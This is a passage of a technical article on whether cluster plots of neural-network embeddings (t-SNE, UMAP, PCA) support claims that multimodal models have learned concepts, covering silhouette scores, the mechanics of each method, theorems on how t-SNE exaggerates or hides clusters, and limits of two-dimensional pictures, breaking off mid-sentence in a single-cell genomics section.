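# Embedding clusters and projection plots as evidence for learned concepts

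## What people infer from a cluster plot

A cluster plot is a two-dimensional picture of the vectors that a neural network computes for a set of inputs. Each dot is one input, such as a photograph or a caption, and inputs with similar vectors should land near each other. Such plots are common in papers on multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input. The dots often form clusters. Someone notices that the inputs in one cluster are all soups, or all normal chest X-rays, and concludes that the model has learned the concept of soup or of a normal chest.

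That conclusion may well be right, but inferring it from the clusters in the plot requires several separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### How a model turns an input into a vector

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent an input. The word also names the space of all such vectors. To get an embedding, a researcher feeds an input through a trained network and records the activity at one chosen layer. In *SEMASIA*, a collection of embeddings from about 1,700 vision models, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) use the last layer before the part that produces the answer. They chose it because earlier layers stay close to the raw image, while the output has already reduced the image to a handful of labels. For one of the models, this layer gives 2,048 numbers per image.

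Many current models produce a separate vector for each token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image), so the researcher must first combine these vectors into one. *SEAM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both text and images as input, averages the vectors of all tokens. The vector behind a dot in a plot can therefore already be a summary before it is projected to two dimensions.

Multimodal models come in two main designs. A dual encoder has a separate network for each modality (each kind of input), and training gives matching inputs similar vectors. CLIP is the best-known example. Liang, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval*, work with a medical descendant of it, BiomedCLIP, in which one network turns an X-ray into 512 numbers and another turns the radiologist's report into 512 more. During training the computer takes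 a batch of N matching pairs, scales every vector to length 1, and compares each image vector v with each text vector t by their dot product. The penalty for image i is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the comparison favours the best match. The penalty is small when the image's own report scores much higher than the other reports in the batch. A mirror-image penalty applies to each text.

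A fusion model combines its inputs into one joint vector. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) study NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a fusion model that controls a robot, in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. In models of this family, one component turns the camera image into tokens, and a language model processes these and the tokens of the written instruction as a single sequence. Averaging over the sequence gives one vector in which image and instruction are no longer separate.

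A captioned photograph appears as two dots when plotted with a dual encoder, one for the image and one for the text, but as a single dot with a fusion model. A dual encoder's image dots often sit apart from its text dots regardless of content, which is called the modality gap. Some papers use a dual encoder but combine its two vectors into one dot. Liang and colleagues, for example, average the two BiomedCLIP vectors and plot the result.

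### From vectors to a picture

No one can see 512 dimensions, so researchers make a projection, a two-dimensional picture of the vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most and plots each vector by its position along the first two, which keeps the most variance of any linear method. The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its near neighbours in the embedding space. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, lists visualising clusters as the typical use of t-SNE and UMAP.

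The procedure is fairly standard. *MCA* (2025), a paper on searches that combine an image with a text, samples 300 vectors of each type at random and runs t-SNE for 1,000 iterations with a fixed random seed. It uses a perplexity of 100, a setting that roughly controls how many neighbours count for each point. *SEAM* uses 30. *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation* (2026) uses 50, and stacks the image and text vectors from three versions of a dataset into one matrix so that one run of t-SNE places them all together.

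Standard t-SNE and UMAP don't use labels, so the colours in a plot are added separately. A match between the colours and the groups of points is informative if the colours show diagnoses that doctors assigned beforehand, but it is expected if the colours come from a clustering algorithm run on the same vectors.

Papers state what they infer from a cluster plot in its caption or the surrounding text. In *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), t-SNE plots of image vectors from SigLIP, a dual encoder similar to CLIP, show sharper boundaries between clusters than plots that use other measures of similarity. The paper takes this as a sign that the image space allows "clearer separation of semantic concepts", and labels the five clusters as fashion, text-heavy images, sketches, household scenes and crowds.

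### Clusters, classes, directions and concepts

A cluster is a group of points closer to one another than to the rest. The clusters in the plot may differ from those in the embedding space. A class is a group defined by labels that people assigned, whether or not its points form a cluster. A direction is a way of moving through the embedding space that changes some property. Researchers often find one by subtracting one vector from another, such as the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the vector for "a portrait of a woman". A concept is a property that people can recognise in new examples and agree on, such as "made of wood".

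One of these four can easily hold without the others. Suppose a collection of photographs contains forty copies of one file, saved at slightly different sizes. Their vectors almost coincide and form a very tight cluster, but a forty-first photograph would share what unites them only if it were the same photograph. Real data do contain duplicates, which de Bodt and colleagues mention among the errors that projections help to uncover.

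Brightness is the opposite case, because photographs run from dark to light without a break. A model could represent brightness precisely along one direction with no gaps, and anyone who looked only for separate clusters would miss it. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a similar pattern in text. Its sentences are scored on an "energy" scale, with states such as Collapse at the low end and Clarity and Unity near the top. UMAP projections of five text representations show a gradient from low to high, and sentences with adjacent scores overlap.

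A class can form several clusters. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a dataset with a class called "abnormal" that t-SNE split into two dense regions, while PCA gave one large region and two small ones. This is unsurprising, since things can be abnormal in unrelated ways. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse problem, in which several classes merge into one cluster. So a plot without a separate cluster for each class does not show that the model failed to tell the classes apart.

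### A number for separation

Many papers back the picture with a silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over all points. It runs from -1 to 1. Take four points in two pairs, with distance 1 within each pair and distance 3 between any two points from different pairs. Every point has a = 1 and b = 3, so the score is (3-1)/3 = 0.67. (Those four points fit in three dimensions, but no flat drawing can reproduce all six distances, so even this tiny example loses something on paper.)

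A high silhouette score does not require a gap between clusters. Suppose points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the line is cut in the middle. For a point at position x in the left half, the mean distance to points in its own half is a = 2x² - x + 1/4, and the mean distance to points in the other half is b = 3/4 - x. The average silhouette s over the whole line is about 0.63. A smoothly varying property such as brightness, cut at an arbitrary point, could also score this well.

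By coincidence, *Reconstruction-Driven Multimodal Representation Learning for Automated Media Understanding* (Benhammou, Kalyan and Kumar, 2025) also reports a silhouette score of 0.63, for a model that combines image, audio and text into 128 numbers. The coincidence does not discredit the paper's clusters, because evenly spread points in 128 dimensions would score far lower. The clusters also match the dataset's labels closely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The silhouette score alone could not have shown whether the clusters reflect what the points depict, because it only measures distances between them.

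### The inference at work

*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) applies the full chain of reasoning to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates images by starting from noise and removing it in steps, guided by a written prompt. The network that removes the noise narrows towards a middle layer, which researchers call H-space. Zeng and colleagues fed in 24,700 captions of food photographs and recorded the activity in H-space as 81,920 numbers per caption. They used t-SNE to draw the plot and HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, to find the clusters. Then they had ChatGPT identify what the captions in a cluster shared.

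Some clusters were predictable groups of soups, sandwiches, pies or salads. Others were odd. The members of cluster 8 had only a square plate in common, and another cluster held rectangular plates. Zeng and colleagues infer that the model gives geometry a lot of weight, perhaps more than ingredients, and that it clearly distinguishes a square from a rectangle. In a separate plot of soups, Asian soups sat towards the top and Western soups towards the bottom, which they take as a hint of a "latent cultural representation".

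According to the implementation notes, the clustering was done in H-space itself, so the square-plate cluster does not depend on the t-SNE projection, but the arrangement of the soups does. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) warn about this kind of reading in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, noting that practitioners often use the plots to study how clusters relate to one another even though the plots often distort the distances between clusters.

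Another worry is that the square-plate cluster may reflect the wording of the captions. Every vector in the study comes from a caption, and captions that contain the phrase "square plate" resemble one another before Stable Diffusion processes them. Zeng and colleagues do not compare their clusters with clusters of the captions' wording, so it is hard to tell how much of the grouping comes from the image generator. Unlike most papers with cluster plots, theirs also reports an intervention. When they add the average vector of the square-plate cluster to H-space while the model generates a new image, square plates appear. This is evidence about what the model does, although it consists of a few example images with no success rate.

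Wulff and colleagues used a similar procedure on the robot model. They collected 24,000 samples from 24 tabletop tasks and grouped the vectors at each layer by repeatedly merging the closest clusters. They then gave the five samples nearest each cluster's centre to another model, LLaVA, which wrote a concept label for the cluster. They concluded that the clusters increasingly separate features of time, space and body movement.

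Judging by their own numbers, that conclusion is weaker than the SCALEX one. On the unprocessed vectors, the procedure found an average of about 15,700 clusters per layer and processing step, or roughly one for every 1.5 samples. After PCA and a reweighting of the tokens, it found about 7. The average silhouette scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. The labels were nearly alike, mostly about picking up objects and putting them in a container. Wulff and colleagues attribute this partly to the low visual variety of robot data and list concept quality as a limitation. Still, if preprocessing can change the count from thousands to about seven, "the clusters in the model" does not yet refer to anything definite.

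### Four steps from dots to concepts

Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. The groups in the plot are groups in the embedding space.
2. Those groups reflect content the model learned, and not how someone collected the data or which modality a point came from.
3. People recognise the same concept in the members of a group.
4. The model uses that concept.

The first step is to infer that clusters in the projection are also clusters in the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that this may not be true. A researcher can skip this step by clustering the vectors directly, as Zeng and colleagues did.

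Real clusters don't always show that a model has learned concepts. Pandolfo and colleagues plot images from seven standard datasets with t-SNE and read compact clusters as concepts, with the centre of each as a prototype. In the same plot, each dataset forms its own cluster. Flowers from different datasets share a region, which supports reading the clusters as concepts, but some of the structure evidently follows the source of the images. The grouping may also already be present in the inputs. Benhammou and colleagues describe their image features in two ways, and according to the more specific one, the features were already scores for the dataset's 50 classes. The joint vectors matched the classes much better than the image features alone, so the fusion added something, but the model did not have to discover the classes from pixels.

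The third step concerns people and is easy to overlook because the names sound natural. In both SCALEX and the robot study, a language model or a vision-language model supplied the names. Neither paper reports asking human judges whether they would have chosen the same names or could use them to sort new examples.

On the fourth inference, a vector can contain information that no later layer uses. Showing that the model uses a concept requires an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal vector and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Adding the square-plate vector is a small example.

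### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting one

How much this matters depends on what the plot is for. De Bodt and colleagues treat projections as a form of exploratory data analysis, the statistician John Tukey's name for looking at data without a fixed hypothesis, and compare the plots to microscopes and telescopes. They say a plot helps people form hypotheses, which they should then test by other means. They credit such plots with discoveries including clusters of retracted papers in a large collection of abstracts.

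Some critics compare the plots to reading tea leaves and would abandon them. De Bodt and colleagues reply that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices, and can distort data even more because they force every point into a discrete group. They concede that a visual impression can mislead and is hard to shake off. The dispute is mainly about using plots to support a claim. All four steps must hold when a plot is the evidence for a learned concept, but a plot can still be useful for prompting someone to check for duplicate files, even if half of its islands are artefacts.

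Papers do use plots in the second way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ahmed, Raza and colleagues, 2026) presents t-SNE and UMAP plots of a text-only detector of fake job advertisements "to prove the effectiveness" of its training method. The method pulls outlying members of a class towards the class centre and pushes the nearest outsiders away, so it optimises for separate groups and a high silhouette score (0.701). Over five random seeds, it did not detect fraud better than simpler training. Its average F1 score, which combines missed frauds with false alarms, was 0.971, against 0.981 for a standard loss with extra synthetic examples of the rare class.

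In the chest X-ray study, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BiomedCLIP with three objectives. The most heavily weighted one pulls together cases with the same label, normal or abnormal. A t-SNE plot of the fine-tuned model showed two well-separated groups, while the plot of the original showed a mixture. They took this to suggest that the fine-tuned model "effectively learns clinically meaningful representations". But when they used each of 400 test X-rays to search for a report, the top result had the right label 95.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model and 97.5% with the original, a difference of seven X-rays. When they used reports to search for X-rays, the fine-tuned model scored 95.0% and the original 93.3%, but general-purpose CLIP scored 100%, although its plot showed only moderate separation.

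## How t-SNE and UMAP produce visible clusters

Both t-SNE and UMAP first identify which vectors are close together in the embedding space. They then move points around a plane until nearby points correspond, as far as possible, to nearby vectors. Neither method copies the distances themselves, and most of the ways a plot can misrepresent the embedding space come from what each method uses instead.

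### t-SNE step by step

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. For each point i, the algorithm converts the squared distances to all other points into affinities, using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The affinities of point i to all the other points sum to 1, even when i is far from all of them, so each affinity measures how close a neighbour is relative to the other points.

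The scale σ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance, and each point has its own σ. The user chooses a perplexity, and t-SNE finds the σ for each point that makes the entropy of its affinities, in bits, equal to the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A point with equal affinity to 30 neighbours and none to the rest has a perplexity of 30. The resulting σ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. A compact cluster and a diffuse one can therefore have the same affinities, so the size of a plotted cluster is a poor guide to the spread of the original vectors.

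The affinity of i to j usually differs from that of j to i. t-SNE adds the two and divides by 2n, where n is the number of points, so that all the values p_ij sum to 1.

The dots in the plane have affinities too, but from a different curve, the Student t-distribution:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}s_{kl}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$$

where y_i is the position of dot i in the plane.

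Switching from a Gaussian to a Student curve addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton called the crowding problem. Verma's slides, *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, illustrate it with three clusters that are equally far apart in many dimensions. In fewer dimensions, some of them have to sit further apart than they should. A Gaussian curve would penalise those long distances heavily and crowd the clusters together, whereas the Student curve penalises them less because it has a heavier tail.

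The heavier tail also widens gaps. For two dots to have a hundredth of the affinity of two dots that coincide, they must be 3.0 units apart under a Gaussian curve with σ = 1, and 9.9 units apart under the Student curve. For a thousandth, the distances are 3.7 and 31.6. So part of the white space between clusters comes from the choice of curve.

t-SNE then looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two tables:

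$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each term is weighted by p_ij, so placing two close neighbours far apart raises the total much more than placing two unrelated points side by side. The computer starts from small random positions and moves every dot a little at a time in the direction that lowers the total. Each move combines a pull towards dots with high affinity in the input and a push away from all the others. The process stops at a local minimum, so different starting positions can give different pictures.

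The last mechanism is early exaggeration, which multiplies all the p_ij by a constant at the start of the run. This strengthens the pull and leaves the push unchanged, so neighbours collapse into tight clumps that can still move around one another. The original paper used a factor of 4 for 50 iterations, and van der Maaten's widely used 2014 version uses 12 for 250. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran this phase with their own settings on 10,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 5. The early exaggeration phase did essentially all the clustering, and the rest of the run only rearranged the result.

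### UMAP step by step

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology and category theory, but they also describe it as a computation on a graph. The computer finds the k nearest neighbours of each point, where k is the setting n_neighbors, and draws an edge to each. With d for the distance to a neighbour and ρ for the distance to the nearest one, the edge from point i to neighbour j has the weight

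$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

UMAP chooses σ for each point so that the weights from that point add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, however far away it is, so even an isolated point is strongly connected to another point. If two points have edges to each other with weights a and b, UMAP merges the edges into one of weight a + b - ab.

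The second half of the algorithm lays out this graph in the plane. It usually starts from a spectral layout, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. It then pulls together dots that share an edge. After each pull, it pushes one of the two dots away from a few others chosen at random, because pushing apart every unconnected pair would take too long.

Two UMAP settings have a large effect on the picture. A small n_neighbors brings out fine detail but tends to split the data into many pieces, while a large value shows the broad layout but loses detail. The other setting, min_dist, controls how tightly dots can pack together. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". The density of an island therefore depends partly on min_dist and is not a property of the model alone.

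McInnes and colleagues also tested UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, a dataset with no clusters. When UMAP used few neighbours, the plots showed structure that came only from sampling noise. The researchers compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars. They advise care with small, noisy samples and leave detecting such spurious plots to further research.

UMAP's published goal is to make similarities in the plane match the edge weights. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the random sampling does to that goal. On paper, the push between two points has weight 1 - w, which is close to 1 for nearly every pair, since nearly all pairs have no edge. The weight that results from the sampling is

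$$r_{ij}=\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where d_i is the total weight of the edges at point i and m is the number of random dots per pull, 5 by default. This shrinks as the dataset grows. On gene-activity data from cells of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 and the actual weight was never above 0.0043.

With so little repulsion, the layout's target changes, and the best similarity in the plane for a pair with weight w is w/(w + r). At r = 0.0043, an edge with a weight of 0.3 has a target of 0.99, while a pair without an edge has a target of 0. UMAP's graded weights therefore become nearly binary, indicating only whether two points are near neighbours. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on the worm data by inverting the weights, so that the furthest of the k neighbours counted most. The plot looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

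Damrich and Hamprecht gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring. The data were already two-dimensional and UMAP started from the correct layout, but it still squeezed the ring's width almost to a line because it pulled all near neighbours as close together as it could. One type of worm cell also formed a thin line in the UMAP plot, although PCA showed these cells clearly spread in two directions. Crisp edges and thin filaments in a UMAP plot are therefore weak evidence that the embedding space has such shapes.

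### When real clusters appear in the plot

There are still good reasons to expect t-SNE to show clusters that exist. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that, when the input is clustered in a precise sense, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast during early exaggeration until it fits in a small ball. The theorem requires enough affinity between points in the same cluster, and the ball's final size depends on their affinity to points outside the cluster. The standard settings meet the theorem's conditions for up to roughly 20,000 points.

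The theorem did not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot, though Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, tracked the centres of the clusters through the run and proved that they stay apart. Under their definition, a cluster is fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as from any dot outside it. Their result requires that squared distances within a cluster concentrate around one value, and that squared distances between clusters be larger by a factor of at least 1 + γ log n, where γ measures how loosely the within-cluster distances concentrate.

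These conditions cover some clusters whose centres are close together relative to the clusters' width. For equally sized spherical Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to constants and logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about d^(1/2). In 512 dimensions, these distances are roughly 5 and 23. PCA and random projections generally merge clusters this close into one cloud. Arora and colleagues also found that when two spherical clusters share a centre and one is at least 1.5 times as wide as the other, t-SNE makes the narrower one visible.

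These results show what happens when the input has clusters. Someone looking at a plot has to reason in the opposite direction, from clusters in the picture to clusters in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger partly address this problem by showing that, with strong exaggeration, the number of separate clusters in the plot is a lower limit on the number in the data. But they assume that the data are clustered, which is often in doubt.

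In one example, they ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions, a shape without clusters. The random start left the line tangled, and later iterations could not untangle it. The same might happen to a smoothly varying property such as brightness. They also showed that early exaggeration, with suitable settings, behaves like spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that finds groups from the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. They warn against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to confirm each other, since the two may agree only because they do nearly the same calculation.

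### One plot for strong and weak clusters

The main result of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) comes from the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's affinities, and therefore its output, unchanged.

The four points in the silhouette example scored 0.67, with squared distances of 1 within each pair and 9 across pairs. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109. The points are then almost equally far apart, at distances of about 10.05 and 10.44, and the silhouette score drops to 0.04.

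Such points do exist. Give each of the four its own new axis and move it √50 along that axis. Any two points then differ by √50 on two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. (Bergam and colleagues prove in general that n points never need more than n - 1 dimensions for this.)

The affinity of a point to its partner after the change is

$$\frac{e^{-101/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-101/2\sigma^2}+2e^{-109/2\sigma^2}}=\frac{e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-1/2\sigma^2}+2e^{-9/2\sigma^2}}$$

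Every term on the left contains the factor e^(-100/2σ²), which cancels and leaves the affinity from before the change. This holds for every σ, so the entropy at each σ is also unchanged, and the perplexity rule selects the same σ as before. With a perplexity of 2, the values are as follows.

| | Original points | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances, within and across pairs | 1 and 9 | 101 and 109 |
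| Distances | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| σ chosen by the perplexity rule | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Affinity to partner | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Affinity to each of the other two | 0.11 | 0.11 |

From here on t-SNE uses only the affinities. Started from the same positions, it draws the same picture for both sets of points.

Multiplying all distances by a constant changes nothing either, because σ grows in proportion. Verma's slides combine the two operations on three points with distances 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 to each distance and then dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010, which form a very nearly equilateral triangle. The same two steps work on any dataset. Bergam and colleagues prove that for every dataset with a positive silhouette score, and for any smaller positive score, there is another dataset with that smaller score and exactly the same possible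 t-SNE plots. A plot can have a perfect score of 1 even when the input's score is arbitrarily close to 0. They prove matching results for two other common measures of cluster separation, the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices.

The recipe can shift and scale any dataset until its points are almost equidistant, so every plot that t-SNE can produce is also a plot of some almost equidistant dataset. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 exactly equidistant points and produced very different t-SNE plots by making carefully chosen changes of at most about 1% to the squared distances. This matters in practice because distances in high-dimensional data often bunch around one value. But because the changes to the 200 points were deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often such small differences produce very different plots.

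The result applies to dual encoders such as CLIP, which compare vectors of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Suppose one model gives matching inputs a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs 0.1, while another gives them 0.52 and 0.50. Shifting and scaling the first model's squared distances produces the second's, so both models get the same t-SNE plot. With two matching pairs, each treated as a cluster, the silhouette score would be 0.67 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

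#### What the constant leaves intact

Adding the same constant to every distance between points doesn't change the order of any point's nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 measurements each. They built an "impostor" dataset whose clusters are far less separated but whose t-SNE plot is nearly the same. A table of the impostor's distances looks almost uniform, yet hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, still finds a corresponding structure. The paper's title fits this result, because t-SNE exaggerated clusters that were present but weak.

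Exaggeration can be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, much as the private axes did in the four-point example. A method unaffected by this added constant can therefore find groups that noise has almost hidden. In one experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances became more alike, but the plot kept showing the two clusters. They mention this benefit and cite earlier work on it.

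Whether the exaggeration does harm depends on the claim. A plot can be decent evidence of which points belong together without showing how far apart the groups are. Many papers make claims about that distance when they compare two plots and report that a new training method gives sharper boundaries. The chest X-ray study has slightly stronger evidence, because its plots went from a mixture to two groups. A constant shift would not have changed the plot, so the fine-tuning probably did change which X-rays were neighbours, though the width of the gap adds little evidence for this.

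Many researchers reduce their vectors with PCA before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact invariance, because PCA discards some of the dimensions that hold the added constant. In tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots but very different silhouette scores.

### Points in the middle and points far away

t-SNE can hide real clusters as well as exaggerate them. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed them as two clear islands. When they added one more point at the mean of the data, the islands disappeared, although PCA on the same 401 points still showed both clusters. The effect also appeared with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

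The middle of a high-dimensional dataset is usually empty. If all points are at squared distance 1 from one another, their mean is at squared distance only about 1/2 from each of them. A point placed at the mean would therefore be the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and would take up affinity that would otherwise go to members of the same cluster.

At a perplexity of 1, adding the mean to a dataset can hide its clusters completely, because each point has affinity only to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove this with two datasets, one with no clusters and one with two. In the clustered dataset, the squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters, and the silhouette score is 0.42. Its mean is at squared distance 1 - 1/(2n) from every point, slightly closer than the other members of that point's cluster. Once the mean is added to each dataset, t-SNE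 can no longer distinguish the two. Nobody uses a perplexity of 1 in practice, but the 400-point experiment and others like it suggest that similar damage occurs at ordinary settings. A researcher who adds the average vector to a plot as a reference mark could cause this damage by accident.

t-SNE plots understate how far extreme outliers are from the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the widest empty strip separating it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points or by 1, whichever is larger. They prove that in a finished t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier was in the input. Their discussion of the theorem gives the limit as roughly 3.6. In their experiments, the ratio was seldom above 0.2.

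Each point's affinities sum to 1 before the averaging step, so afterwards even the most remote point has a total affinity of at least 1/(2n) to the others. In the plane, the total affinity of the dot representing that point shrinks as the dot moves away. Beyond a certain distance, the pull is stronger than the push, and the dot moves back towards the rest.

In a test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, the frauds counted as outliers in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of them apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in. t-SNE could similarly place unusual inputs to a multimodal model, such as corrupted images, inside an ordinary-looking cluster.

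The most relevant test used 2,225 BBC news articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. RoBERTa, a language model, turned each article into 1,024 numbers. Bergam and colleagues added 220 points between the groups, about 10% of the dataset, making each one by averaging one of two cluster centres with ten randomly chosen articles. This roughly halved the plot's silhouette score, which they computed from the topic labels of the original articles only. When they instead added 1,100 far outliers, equal to about half the number of articles, the topic clusters did not get worse.

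So the number of added points matters less than where they are. The 220 points were added as a deliberate attack, but mixtures of topics also occur in ordinary data. A collection of captioned images, for example, may well contain many that combine two subjects, and it would be worth checking whether they have a similar effect.

### How far the problems extend to UMAP

Bergam and colleagues repeated several of these tests with UMAP. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no theorems to support them.

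The exaggeration of weak clusters largely carries over to UMAP. It drew similar clusters for the blood cells and for the nearly equidistant impostor, but put them in different places, so the invariance is not exact. The formula for the edge weights partly explains the similarity. UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, which cancels a constant added to the plain distances. A constant added to the squared distances generally doesn't cancel completely. It makes no difference in the four-point example because each point has only two distinct distances. With three neighbours per point, the weights there are 1 and 0.29 before and after. Damrich and Hamprecht's analysis suggests another reason. If the layout depends mostly on which points are among each point's k nearest neighbours, a change that preserves the ranking of neighbours should largely preserve the clusters.

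UMAP was also extremely unstable on the 200 almost equidistant points, where tiny changes again gave very different plots.

The single-point attack, with one point placed in the middle of 1,000, did less damage to UMAP than to t-SNE, but several points could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP may be more resistant because the connection weights in its graph are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so the central point counts as just one neighbour out of k.

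Like t-SNE, UMAP places outliers close to the other points. It tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE leaves them at the edge, and on the BBC articles this could make the clusters themselves worse. This placement is roughly what one would expect, because UMAP always gives the edge between an outlier and its nearest neighbour a weight of 1.

### Why a flat picture must misplace some neighbours

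A better algorithm might avoid some of these faults. The same three researchers asked what any method could achieve. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents a dataset as a graph with an edge between each pair of neighbours. A picture preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all neighbours are closer than r and all non-neighbours are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every neighbour pair by measuring distances in the picture. With smaller α, some neighbours can be farther apart than some non-neighbours.

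A two-dimensional plot can't always keep neighbours close together and non-neighbours apart. Suppose one point has many neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. A plain photograph of a plate might be like this, if it resembles photographs of soups, pies, salads and other dishes that don't resemble each other. If the plot must place these neighbours within distance r of the central point but more than r from one another, any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so at most five fit. With a sixth, the plot must either separate true neighbours or bring non-neighbours together. Spaces with more dimensions have room for more points.

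Snoeck and colleagues prove that this is the normal case among all possible graphs. In Euclidean space with α = 1, all but a vanishing share of graphs on n points need at least about n/15 dimensions, or about 20 for 300 points. Even if the target can be any space with a notion of distance and α is well below 1, the required dimension still grows with the logarithm of n for almost all graphs, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for datasets of every size.

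A result about "almost all graphs" is only weak evidence about real data. In a typical graph of this kind, a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is connected, so each of 300 points would have about 150 neighbours. Neighbour graphs of images are much sparser and more orderly. Snoeck and colleagues also have a theorem for graphs where every point has the same small number of neighbours, for which the required dimension grows more slowly. For 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each and α = 1, their formula gives a lower bound of less than two dimensions, which doesn't rule out a faithful flat picture. At the sizes people usually plot, the star is the more convincing argument.

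Clusters don't remove the obstacle unless they are extreme. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs with more edges within clusters than between them. If every member of a cluster is a neighbour of every other member and α is at most 1, the required dimension depends on the number of clusters, not the number of points. It does depend on the number of points if some members of a cluster aren't neighbours, or if α is above 1, which requires a clear gap between neighbours and non-neighbours.

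None of this contradicts the guarantees of Arora and colleagues, which concern whole clusters. A plot can put every soup in one cluster and every pie in another and still get the neighbours of individual soups wrong. There is also a limit to how many whole clusters a plane can keep apart. A volume argument in Verma's slides shows that a d-dimensional picture separating k clusters at resolution ρ must satisfy d ≥ log k / log(1/ρ). In a plane with a resolution of a tenth, that allows at most 100 clusters, fewer than the number of classes in many image datasets.

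In the theorems of Snoeck and colleagues, a picture fails if it misplaces even one pair. The theorems do not establish what fraction of the neighbourhoods in a real dataset a two-dimensional plot can preserve.

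## What a projection preserves and how to check one

Researchers can measure how many of a point's nearest neighbours in real data remain its nearest neighbours in a plot. Biologists who study single cells have had a heated dispute over these measurements. In their plots, each dot is one cell, and its vector lists the activity of thousands of genes. They usually reduce each vector to a few dozen numbers with PCA, then run t-SNE or UMAP on the result. They read the clusters in the plot as cell types, much as others read clusters of photographs as concepts.

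### The elephant dispute

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, looked up each cell's 30 nearest neighbours twice, once in the gene data and once in the plot. They compared the two sets, A and B, by their Jaccard distance:
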